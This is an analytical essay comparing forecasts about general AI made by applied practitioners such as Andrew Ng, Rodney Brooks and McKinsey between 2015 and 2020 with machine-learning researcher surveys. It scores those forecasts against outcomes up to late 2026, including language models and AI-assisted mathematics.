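# Why Practitioners Building Narrow Commercial AI Misjudged the Arrival of General Capabilities

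## Narrow products, general models and three kinds of forecast

Between about 2015 and 2020, many people who built artificial intelligence (AI) products for companies said that general AI was decades or centuries away. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the US National Science and Technology Council reported and endorsed a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". Less than four years later, one model could translate, answer trivia questions and do simple arithmetic without separate training for any of these tasks. By 2026 its successors were improving on published results in number theory.

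Some product builders may not have been wrong, because they were talking about something that may still not have arrived. Building products may also not explain the mistakes that others made, since university researchers and habitual forecasters may have been just as surprised.

### A photo tagger from 2016

Facebook launched automatic alt text, a tool that describes photos to blind users, in April 2016. In an example from Fortune (2016), someone posts a picture captioned "Sunday night splurge!" and a blind friend learns that the image may contain pizza and food.

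Facebook engineers reported that they built the tool by collecting and labelling millions of example photos and training a neural network on them, partly by supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. They picked about 100 of the concepts the network could recognize, such as beard, boat, pizza and snow, and avoided any that were open to interpretation. They also required a precision of at least 0.8, meaning that at least four in five photos tagged "boat" had to contain one. A separate step combined the words in a fixed order to form sentences like "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor." The work took ten months. At the required precision, the tool found at least one concept in more than half of the photos on Facebook.

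Narrow AI means a system that its developers build and train for one task or a small family of tasks. The tagger is a clear case, since users could not ask it questions such as whether the pizza looked burnt. Five years later, Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) reported that the company had lengthened the list of concepts more than tenfold. The system gave better descriptions but still performed the same task.

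The National Science and Technology Council concluded from products like these that nobody could extend one solution into general intelligence, because each narrow application seemed to need its own methods. That was reasonable to believe in 2016 for people working on a project like Facebook's.

### From GPT-2 to late 2026

A model has general capabilities if it can do many different tasks without separate training for each. These capabilities came from pretraining, in which developers train one large model on broad data before applying it to any particular task. To give the model a task, the user types a request, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text.

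The best-known landmarks came from OpenAI. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but it could also do some rudimentary translation, summarizing and question answering, though less well than specialized systems. Its writing sometimes contained impossibilities, such as fires burning under water. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger and received every task purely as text. With some examples in the prompt, it scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. This was a record among systems that answer without looking anything up, including those tuned for the test. GPT-3 still did poorly on some reading and inference tests. In 2022 OpenAI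 released ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 with a free chat interface, and warned in its launch post (OpenAI, 2022) that the answers were sometimes plausible-sounding but wrong.

By late 2026, general models were operating computers, writing and testing software, working on legal documents and contributing to research mathematics. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The model also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best figure of 240. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, listed under computer use.

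### AGI and HLMI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger notion, meaning AI about as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition included self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve new kinds of problem. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes that wording as evidence that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people who write them.

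Whether an existing model counts as AGI depends on the definition used. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models did things that nobody had directly trained them to do, as the science journalist George Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard, across ten cognitive domains, and scores GPT-4, released in 2023, at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes Google DeepMind's scale of levels, on which the systems of about 2024 count only as "Emerging AGI", below the level that requires the skill of a median skilled adult at most tasks.

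GPT-6 Astra has not settled whether AGI has arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said in September 2026 that it had. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither offered a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that any definition like "better than people at most tasks" has a weakness, because whoever makes the claim chooses the tasks and can add or drop some afterwards.

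Surveys of researchers tend to use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The paper adapted the term from an earlier survey, where it meant only a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical human. The newer definition is so demanding that a machine that matched people at everything but cost ten times their wages would not meet it, though it would be AGI on most definitions.

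So general capabilities can exist without AGI, and AGI can exist without HLMI. Musser points out that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. ChatGPT therefore disproves a practitioner's prediction that every new language task would keep needing its own labelled dataset, but not a 2017 prediction that AGI was decades away.

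The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the definitions are nearly the same. When Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents about the full automation of labour, a logically similar question, the group's forecast for a 50% chance was 122 years away instead of 45. A change caused by wording alone is called a framing effect, and this one is larger than most of the disagreements between named experts. A remark about "general AI" that doesn't define the term could imply any date in that range.

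### Four groups, and the people in two of them

An applied practitioner mainly builds or manages AI products for customers or users, like the team behind the photo tagger. Academic researchers work at universities. Frontier-lab researchers work at the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Forecasters make predictions regularly and track their accuracy. A superforecaster is a forecaster with a proven record of accuracy in past tournaments. A domain expert is anyone with expertise in the subject of an AI application or forecast, such as a mathematician, virologist or AI researcher, and may also belong to any of the other groups.

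Many people belong to two groups. The paper by Brown and colleagues lists Jared Kaplan under both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI. Miles Brundage published a scorecard of personal predictions about AI in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) and was named on OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 a year later. Of the people Grace and colleagues surveyed, 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry, so some worked in both.

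That survey is also of limited use here because its "industry" category mixes people who ship products with people who do research at large laboratories. Everyone in the sample had published at one of two machine learning conferences, which excluded, for example, an engineer who maintained a fraud detector and never published. For individual statements, the workable rule is to classify speakers by their main job on the day they spoke.

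### Capability, product, AGI

"AI can't do that" might mean that no system anywhere can do the task, or that no system does it reliably and cheaply enough for a company to sell. It might also mean that AGI is far off, with the task standing in for intelligence in general. People constantly conflated these claims, often without noticing.

Facebook's engineers were more careful than most. They acknowledged that in 2016 researchers could already make a network write a free-form sentence about a photo. Facebook used a list of tags instead because the captioning methods were not accurate enough for the photos people actually post. As far as anyone can tell, this claim about the product was correct, but quoted without its context it would read like a claim about what neural networks can do.

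A translation agency's manager who said in 2017 that machines would never handle contracts could be right that clients would keep paying a person to check every clause, but wrong that no machine would ever produce a good draft. If the manager added that AGI must therefore be a century away, that would be a separate claim, which neither the quality of the drafts nor the clients' choices would settle.

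Survey questions also differ in whether they concern capability or deployment. Grace and colleagues asked when 32 milestones would become feasible, which is mostly a question about capability. For translation, the machine only had to match someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. The telephone-banking milestone, however, required it to serve callers "without annoying customers more than humans", which is close to asking whether a bank could deploy it.

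The distinction still holds even though models have improved. Burnell and colleagues, who propose testing AI on ten human cognitive faculties, say that such tests do not replace trials on the actual workflow where a company plans to use the system. People can make mistaken inferences in both directions. The National Science and Technology Council warned against inferring broad intelligence from a machine's mastery of one task, but it did not warn against concluding from a product's failure that the capability is far away.

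### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs a date before anyone can score it. The council's report predicts no general AI "for at least decades", which sets no clear deadline. Its covering letter calls broadly applicable machine intelligence at or above the human level very unlikely "in the next 20 years", which anyone can check in 2036, given an agreed definition. A probability would make that forecast easier to score, since "very unlikely" could mean 2% or 15%. Even with a clear date, a long-range forecast is hard to judge fairly early on, because someone checking a prediction of "not before 2060" in 2026 could find it already wrong but could not yet confirm it.

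The usual summary of a forecast is its 50% year, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has an even chance of happening. Surveys often report the median forecast, the middle answer in the group. Grace and colleagues instead averaged their respondents' whole probability curves, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years of 2016 and a 10% chance within 9.

People tend to leave out the second number when they retell the result. If HLMI had arrived in 2025, journalists would have written that the experts were off by 36 years. Yet the experts had given that outcome a 10% chance, and such outcomes should happen about one time in ten. The arrival would still shift the odds fourfold in favour of a rival forecaster who had put the chance at 40%, but it would not show on its own that 10% was unreasonable.

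Probability forecasts have to be judged in batches. The standard measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Brier score = average of (*p* − outcome)²

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Perfect foresight scores 0 and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so the useful range is only 0 to 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22 for 2017, doing best in familiar areas and where there was a trend to extrapolate, and worse when relying on a few bullish experts.

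Levermore (2023) applied the same measure to the 2016 survey's narrower milestones. The experts' median forecasts scored 0.21. They implied that 9 milestones would be met by early 2023, and Levermore judged that 10 had been. Multiplying all the forecast times by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. So the researchers' forecasts for these tasks were not noticeably too late, at least as of early 2023. This result depends on one person's judgment of which milestones had been met, based only on public evidence.

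Systematic bias means errors that lean the same way across a group, beyond what chance or a shared surprise explains. Even a long run of misses in one direction may not show such bias, because one surprise can affect many AI milestones. If language models improve faster than anyone expected, then translation, essay writing and question answering all come early, and what looks like a dozen failed forecasts is closer to one. Attributing practitioners' errors to their work therefore requires evidence that people in other jobs did better when they faced the same surprise and answered the same question at about the same time.

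## What applied practitioners said from 2015 to 2020, and how it turned out

Andrew Ng gave the period its best-known dismissal of the dangers of advanced AI. Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and had earlier taught machine learning at Stanford and helped create Google Brain, Google's deep learning project. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a San Francisco conference in March 2016, according to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. Lynch (2017) reported the same comparison from a talk at Stanford a year later, and Ng gave a longer version in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an undated interview from his time at Baidu. Harris (2015), in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, had already set out his technical reasoning.

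Rodney Brooks's predictions are much easier to score because most of them have a year attached. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review it every January until 2050. Brooks joined the MIT faculty in 1984 and directed its AI laboratory, but he also started several robot companies, including iRobot and Rethink Robotics (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Rethink was still delivering robots to factories in 2018, so he counts here as an applied practitioner, though one with four decades of research experience.

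In 2017, the consulting firm McKinsey used experts' assessments to estimate when technology would match people at various workplace abilities. Its 2023 report *The economic potential of generative AI* revised those dates. McKinsey mostly advises companies on AI, so its dates show at best what people in that business believed.

In the table, "AGI only" marks claims about human-level, conscious or hostile machines, which commit the speaker to nothing about lesser abilities.

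| Speaker and job | Date | Claim | Type | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Baidu | September 2015, to Harris | Talking to a computer as naturally as to a person is "a distant goal" | Undated | People could talk aloud with ChatGPT by the start of 2024 |
| Ng | Baidu years, to Splinter | Some AI may turn evil, "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands" | AGI only | Open |
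| Ng | Baidu years, to Splinter | Human-level AI needs "significantly different algorithms and ideas" | Undated | Disputed |
| Ng | March 2016, in Higginbotham | AI "will replace jobs in the next couple of years" | Dated, but with no number | Too vague to score |
| Private-sector experts, as summed up by the US National Science and Technology Council | October 2016 | No general AI "for at least decades" | AGI only | Open, and dependent on the definition |
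| Ng | March 2017, in Lynch | AI will transform almost every industry "in the next several years" | Loosely dated | Slower than that |
| McKinsey, consultants | 2017 | Technology will match the median person at understanding language in 2027 at the earliest | Dated | McKinsey moved the date to 2023 |
| McKinsey | 2017 | Automation of half of all work activities around 2053 | Dated | Open; McKinsey moved the date to 2045 |
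| Rodney Brooks, founder, Rethink Robotics | 1 January 2018 | A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, between 2023 and 2027 | Dated | Met in 2023 by large language models, on Brooks's own scoring |
| Brooks | 1 January 2018 | A conversational agent with long-term context, deployed in 2025 | Dated | Too optimistic, on Brooks's own scoring |
| Brooks | 1 January 2018 | Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city, no earlier than 2032 | Dated | Waymo runs something close; Brooks disputes that it is driverless |
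| Brooks | 1 January 2018 | A lab demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from van to hallway, no earlier than 2025 | Dated | None by mid-2026 |
| Brooks | 1 January 2018 | A robot that seems as intelligent as a dog, no earlier than 2048 | Dated | Open |

### Ng on Mars, language and jobs

Ng told Splinter that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and gave the same span at Stanford for AI becoming sentient. When Splinter's interviewer asked about sentient AI in 40 years, Ng replied that human-level AI would need different algorithms, and the interviewer remarked that this did not answer the question. Ng gave no date in any of the four pieces for human-level AI or for a model that could write, translate and code, although the Mars remark is easy to remember as a forecast that AGI was centuries away.

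Ng claimed some authority from building products. "For those of us shipping AI technology," he said, there was no realistic path from the current work to software that turned evil. That wording limits the claim to the software Ng and his colleagues were writing, and about that software he was probably right. Nobody turned Baidu's system for predicting clicks on adverts into a general model. But his claim couldn't rule out what other people's work might lead to.

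Ng's technical reasoning was better than his joke. He told Harris that supervised learning, which produced almost all the economic value of AI, was a very narrow form of learning, and that computers were nowhere near the human ability to look at unlabelled data and discover things about the world. He described well what was missing, and pretraining supplied it less than three and a half years later with GPT-2. Ng also said that computing power and data drove much of the progress in machine learning, an opinion he called unpopular in academia, and compared them to a rocket's engine and fuel. So in 2015 he had already identified two of the main ingredients of the later breakthrough, but he still expected the gap between computers and humans to last.

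Ng's argument from translation has held up less well. He told Splinter that machine translation systems had "read" nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas too. His premise still holds, since today's models also train on far more text than any person reads. But a system can learn much less efficiently than a person and still become better than most people at a task, if its developers can supply enough text and computing power. Whether pretraining counts as a "significantly different" idea is debatable. The training goal changed, and the network design behind today's language models dates from 2017, but these are still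 neural networks that adjust their weights to reduce errors.

Two of Ng's remarks concerned particular abilities, which makes them easier to check. In the first, Ng asked whether a computer could handle natural speech such as "Please call Carol at 555-1000 … no, wait, 1005", and said that talking to a machine as one talks to a person would not come "anytime soon". People were holding spoken conversations with ChatGPT about eight years later. Eight years is a long way off for a manager planning next year's product, so Ng may have meant something close to what happened. In the second, Ng said computers would some day be creative, but that "this might be hundreds of years from now". In 2023, McKinsey estimated that computers would reach median human creativity on business tasks at about that time. This remark was further off than any other from the table's period, though Ng had hedged and was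 mainly arguing that creativity is less mysterious than people think.

Ng expected AI to change products and jobs quickly. He told the 2016 audience that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years, and suggested a basic income, or paying people to study, to reduce the harm. He didn't say how many jobs, so even one layoff would make the statement true. But his remedies suggest that he meant a large number, and there was no large wave of AI layoffs by 2018.

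A year later he could hardly think of an industry that AI would not transform in the next several years. "Transform" has no clear threshold either, but the evidence points to a slower pace. McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI* includes a survey of sales and marketing executives conducted after ChatGPT's release. About 65% said their organizations used machine learning only sometimes or rarely, and around 60% said they rarely or never used generative AI. Sales and marketing was one of the areas where McKinsey saw the most to gain.

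Ng expected advanced general AI to be very remote and commercial adoption to be quick. As far as anyone can judge, he was too pessimistic about general AI and too optimistic about adoption, which fits badly with the idea that product builders were simply pessimistic about AI.

Lynch also reports Ng's 2017 remark that talent was scarce because a company had to customize AI for its own business and could not just download an open-source package and apply it. That was true at the time, but general models have since made it possible to apply AI to a good deal of office work without such customization. Ng was describing the job as it stood in 2017, so his remark should not be counted as a failed forecast.

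### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks (2018) began the list in *My Dated Predictions* from the general rule that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works. Most of the predictions apply this rule to a particular product and take the form "no earlier than" some year. Fewer have a "by" date, and a few are labelled "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defines as not before 2050.

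Brooks's 2018 predictions have done well on the whole. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the eighth annual review, judged that they had held up "pretty well", with a slight lean towards optimism. In the middle of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks called seven more of them before their dates had passed, leaving 19 open. None of the events in those seven predictions had happened. One prediction was that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Some readers in 2018 took offence at such pessimism, but the share in 2025 was under 8.5%. Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not run in 50 large American cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, served five in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026.

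A "no earlier than" forecast, however, is still correct if the product never arrives, and choosing a later date makes the forecast safer. Brooks acknowledges this. He now considers two of his predictions about people on Mars "wildly optimistic", but still expects to mark both as "not wrong" when their dates come. His "by" forecasts are riskier. He expected regular suborbital tourist flights, more than once a week, by 2026, and conceded that this was too optimistic after Blue Origin paused its programme for two years.

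Brooks made 14 predictions under the heading of robotics, AI and machine learning, and very few of them bear on general capabilities. Six concern what academics, journalists or investors would think, such as a forecast that the popular press would start running stories about the end of deep learning by 2020. Another six concern robots that have dexterous hands, get around a cluttered home, lift elderly people out of bed, deliver parcels, or have something like the mind of a dog or a six-year-old. The other two concern the conversational agent and an AI system with "an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse, which he expected no earlier than 2030. None of the predictions is about when a machine will write a working program, translate a contract or prove a theorem. Brooks's good score is therefore mostly evidence about machines in the physical world, where progress has been slow.

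Brooks's forecast of a "next big thing" beyond deep learning comes closest to predicting the arrival of language models. He had said that it would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody had already published papers on it. ChatGPT became the centre of attention in 2023, and the key paper, on the network design called the transformer, had appeared in June 2017. Brooks says "No and yes" when he considers whether he saw language models coming. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that the next big thing would be language models. At the start of 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

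Even "no and yes" looks generous. A stricter judge would credit Brooks with the date but mark the substance wrong. In 2018 he expected people to notice the limits of deep learning and move on to something beyond it. Instead, developers made the networks much larger and trained them on more text. The resulting language models are still deep learning. McKinsey classes them that way, and Brooks explains in the same scorecard that they are built on the same kind of network with many more layers.

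Brooks judged his prediction about conversational agents more strictly. He had expected a deployed system in 2025 that kept long-term context and did not fall into repeated patterns. In January 2024 he said ChatGPT met the second condition but not the first, because it remembered nothing beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later he scored the prediction as too optimistic, saying that language models would need some form of episodic memory. ChatGPT has been able to carry notes from one conversation to the next since 2024, so another judge might have called the prediction roughly met.

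The driverless taxi is the hardest case to score. Waymo's passengers can choose their own pick-up and drop-off points, years before the 2032 date. Brooks has a category for such cases, "hemming and hawing", which covers achievements that look like what was predicted but fall short of what everyone had promised. He points out that Waymo's cars depend on instructions from remote staff when they can't handle a situation. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, so many cars requested help at dark traffic lights that they blocked intersections. Gig workers also earn around $20 for jobs like closing a door that a passenger left open.

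The objection is fair, because the cars promised in 2018 were supposed to need no such help. But it also lets a pessimistic forecaster avoid being proved wrong almost indefinitely, since most new technology depends on people somewhere. Brooks does not always rely on it. For the prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count services like Waymo's, which made it easier to prove him wrong.

Brooks said the biggest surprise of the eight years was in rocketry. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, a growth rate of 38% a year. He had made no specific prediction about Falcon 9 and did not foresee anything like this volume. Falcon 9 was an exception to the rule he started from, that adoption is usually slow after a demonstration. A company with money and a product that already works can sometimes scale it up very fast, and OpenAI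 did much the same with language models.

### McKinsey's 2017 dates

The McKinsey estimates come closest in this record to a forecast of general capabilities, because they cover each ability separately and can be compared with a later version. The dates below are approximate and come from McKinsey's description of its chart, which compares technology with the median human worker on business tasks.

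| Ability | Estimate in 2017 | Estimate in 2023 | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | 2055 | 2025 | 30 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | 25 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 | 20 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 | 17 |
| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 | 10 |
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
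| Generating novel patterns and categories | 2023 | 2020 | 3 |

Three other abilities did not move: generating language, articulating output and sensory perception. None moved later.

For the largest shift, in understanding language, the 2023 report gives a different pair of dates. It moves the *earliest* year for median human performance from 2027 to 2023. Both pairs can be right if 2027 was the early end of a wide range in 2017 and 2055 came much later in it. If so, the experts had considered something close to what happened possible but unlikely.

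The revision also rests on judgements rather than tests. McKinsey collected them within months of ChatGPT's release, when excitement was high and the firm had consulting work on generative AI to sell. Some of the new dates look better in hindsight than others. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score leaves little doubt that machines now reason better than the median worker about mathematics, but its much lower AutomationBench score is weaker evidence about their reasoning in office work. Still, the 2017 dates for creativity and reasoning, which were in the 2040s, were clearly too late.

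McKinsey's ranges narrowed between the two rounds, which the 2023 report attributed to greater confidence about when the abilities would arrive. This is odd, because McKinsey had just moved several dates by 20 years or more, which seems like a reason to widen the ranges.

McKinsey's forecast for automation moved much less. In 2017 its scenarios had half of working time automated by some date between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. In 2023 the range was 2030 to 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. Its estimate of the share of working hours that existing technology could automate in principle rose from about 50% to between 60% and 70%. The adoption dates are later than the capability dates because they also allow for the time it takes to build a working product, the cost of the technology compared with wages, and the spread of new methods across countries. Brooks similarly distinguishes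 the speeds of research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change across the economy, and thinks people go wrong by assuming they are all the same. The practitioners of 2017 look reasonable so far on deployment, but McKinsey's experts expected several of the abilities that matter most for general models to arrive decades later than they did.

### Has the thing they doubted arrived?

Ng and Brooks can both reply that the things they called remote have still not happened. Nobody has shown that an AI system is sentient. No robot is as attentive as a dog, and Brooks does not expect one to understand people as well as a six-year-old does until after 2050. Nobody can yet call the private-sector consensus of 2016 wrong without first choosing a definition of AGI. This defence mostly works for the "AGI only" claims, and it would be wrong to count any of them as a failed forecast as of 2026.

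The reasons behind the claims are harder to defend. Ng and the council both based their claims on how narrow AI was at the time, and GPT-3 had made that argument outdated by 2020. A person can still believe that AGI is far away, but now needs different arguments.

Ng used the Mars comparison to argue that working on the risks of advanced AI was not yet productive. He told the 2016 conference that he had no objection to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one. Whether that was good advice depends on when powerful systems arrive, and they need not be sentient to cause trouble. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, also named no date but drew the opposite practical conclusion. According to Splinter, he made an AI ethics board a condition of Google's purchase of the company. The contrast may reflect their jobs, since Hassabis ran a research laboratory, but two people are too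 few to establish that.

Brooks has not changed his view much. In January 2026 he called the current enthusiasm the craziest of the many cycles he had seen in 50 years in the field. He thinks language models produce something that sounds like an answer, and that "boxing in" what they can say and do makes them better, while further training does not necessarily. When he first used ChatGPT, he asked for help with a compiler on a new Apple chip, and it invented library functions. He grants that coding assistants have made progress since then, but describes coding as a high-impact and narrow use. That description is hard to reconcile with the models of late 2026, because the same model that writes and tests software also contributes to number theory.

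Brooks's new forecasts, which run to the start of 2036, are harder to score than his old ones. He predicts that robot hands ready for deployment will "remain pathetic" compared with human hands, which will require a judgment about what counts as "pathetic". He also predicts that language models that can explain which data led to which output will be the key to deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid. He says the new predictions are about whether things will happen within the decade, rather than when, as before.

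### Who gets quoted

Product builders also made some of the most overconfident forecasts of the period, including the promises of driverless cars. A collection of only those forecasts would make practitioners look as if they expect too much too soon. In a more recent example, selective quotation could make people who build humanoid robots look like either dreamers or sceptics. Brooks cites a chief executive who said that the company's robots would be in 10% of American homes by 2030. He also quotes a Wall Street Journal story from December 2025 in which other company leaders tried to lower expectations, one of them saying that the machines were "not yet well defined products".

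The best-known remarks are not a representative sample of what practitioners believed. Ng's Mars remark spread because it was short and funny, while an engineer who privately expected rapid progress, or had no view, would have left nothing to quote. The remarks also address different questions. Interviewers asked Ng about killer robots because Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had been talking about them, and nobody asked what a single model might do by 2020. Other well-known statements are even narrower, such as Ng's rule of thumb about tasks that take a person a second of thought, or the warning about computing costs from Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI. It would make little sense to count all of these as predictions of when AGI would arrive.

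Repeated quotation also inflates the number of opinions. Ng's Mars comparison appears in three of the four pieces but should count only once. Almost none of the remarks came with a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Brooks provides the best evidence because he fixed the wording and dates of his predictions in advance, but he chose the questions himself and is only one person.

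## What researchers and forecasters said in the same years

Machine learning researchers left a better record of their expectations than product builders did. In May and June 2016, a few weeks after Facebook launched its photo tagger, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and four colleagues asked hundreds of researchers the same questions about when AI would reach various abilities. Their answers are the closest comparison for the views of Ng and Brooks. The comparison is loose because Ng was mostly answering journalists' questions about killer robots, while the researchers were asked about tasks such as writing essays, folding laundry and playing Go.

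### The 2016 survey

Grace and colleagues sent a survey to 1,634 people who had published at the previous year's NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so people with strong opinions about it had no special reason to answer.

Taken together, the respondents gave HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, an even chance of arriving by 2061. Their individual forecasts differed widely. People with first degrees from Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those with first degrees from North America put it 74 years away. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who ran a similar survey in 2017, got median dates of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists.

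The respondents may not have thought much about these dates. A third said they had thought about the timing of HLMI only a little or very little. The fuller results in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also show that more than half guessed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher, and many of them must have been wrong.

Ng's impatience with talk of imminent AGI seems to have been common among researchers. When Grace's team asked which misunderstandings lay behind public worries about AI, 74 people gave an example. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away AGI is, and two said that people overestimate it. The gap is large, even though asking about worries favored the first answer.

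### Eight milestones, ten years on

The HLMI forecasts remain unresolved, so the survey's narrower questions about 32 milestones are more useful for scoring. Each respondent got four milestones at random, and at least 24 people answered each one. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to try. This makes the forecasts awkward to score, because a lab may never try.

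The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), scored all 32 milestones in mid-2023, a few months after Levermore did. The table updates eight forecasts to late 2026. Seven come from that list, and the eighth, truck driving, comes from a separate set of questions about whole occupations, where the machine had to do the job better and more cheaply than a person.

| Milestone | 50% year in the 2016 survey | What happened | Result |
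|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | Met in 2021, according to Alexander | Three years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Met in 2023, according to Alexander | Three years early |
| Translate as well as a fluent but untrained person | 2024 | Unmet in mid-2023; very likely met since | About on time |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | A program solved every problem of the December 2025 contest | About 25 years early |
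| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Mostly met in 2026 | More than 30 years early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Driverless freight on a few routes | Open |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Unmet in mid-2023 | Late |
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Unmet in mid-2023 | Late |

Some dates in Alexander's table differ from those in the 2016 paper because the researchers answered two versions of each question. Alexander used the simple medians from one version, while the paper combines both. In his most striking example, the respondents predicted the history essay for 2023, the year he thinks AI managed it. The paper gives 2026. An error of three years is still good for a ten-year forecast, but less remarkable.

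The translation milestone is hard to judge because it covers most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones. Alexander and Levermore both marked it as unmet in 2023. Today's general models translate contracts and conversation well enough that an untrained bilingual person would struggle to match them, so the forecast of 2024 looks about right.

The mathematics forecasts were the worst. The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates that most entrants find extremely hard. While the December 2025 exam was in progress, an official proctor passed the problems to staff at Axiom, a start-up. Its program AxiomProver solved all 12, eight of them within the exam time, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). The program wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*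 records that the first problem took 110 minutes and 652 lines of proof. The last four solutions came in the days after the exam, but it would be odd to count the milestone as unmet for that reason, given what general models have done in research mathematics since then.

Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that journals had accepted papers that paired ordinary written proofs with AxiomProver's Lean proofs. Machines clearly prove publishable results now, but the full milestone for publishable theorems also requires a machine to do this routinely, at the level of top journals, and to think of the theorems itself. Whether machines meet the last condition is debatable, because people still choose many of the problems.

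The median respondent asked for a probability gave each of these two milestones a 5% chance of happening within ten years. If an event happens after a 5% forecast, the forecast's Brier score is 0.90, which is close to the worst possible. When Levermore calculated the average of 0.21 in 2023, both milestones still counted in the researchers' favour. Reversing those two results alone would raise the average to about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything, though a proper rescoring would have to re-examine the other 30 milestones. The two misses are also closer to one surprise than two, because they have much the same cause.

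Progress on physical tasks, by contrast, has been slower than researchers expected. They forecast laundry folding by 2022. Robot makers showed machines folding clothes in 2024 and 2025, but much more slowly than a shop worker. The forecast date for truck driving, 2027, has not yet arrived. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025, but this is far from doing the whole job better and more cheaply than people do.

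Levermore found a similar pattern in 2023, with AI progressing faster than forecast in text and coding but more slowly in games and robotics. The respondents had answered about two months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, which may have made games look easier than other tasks.

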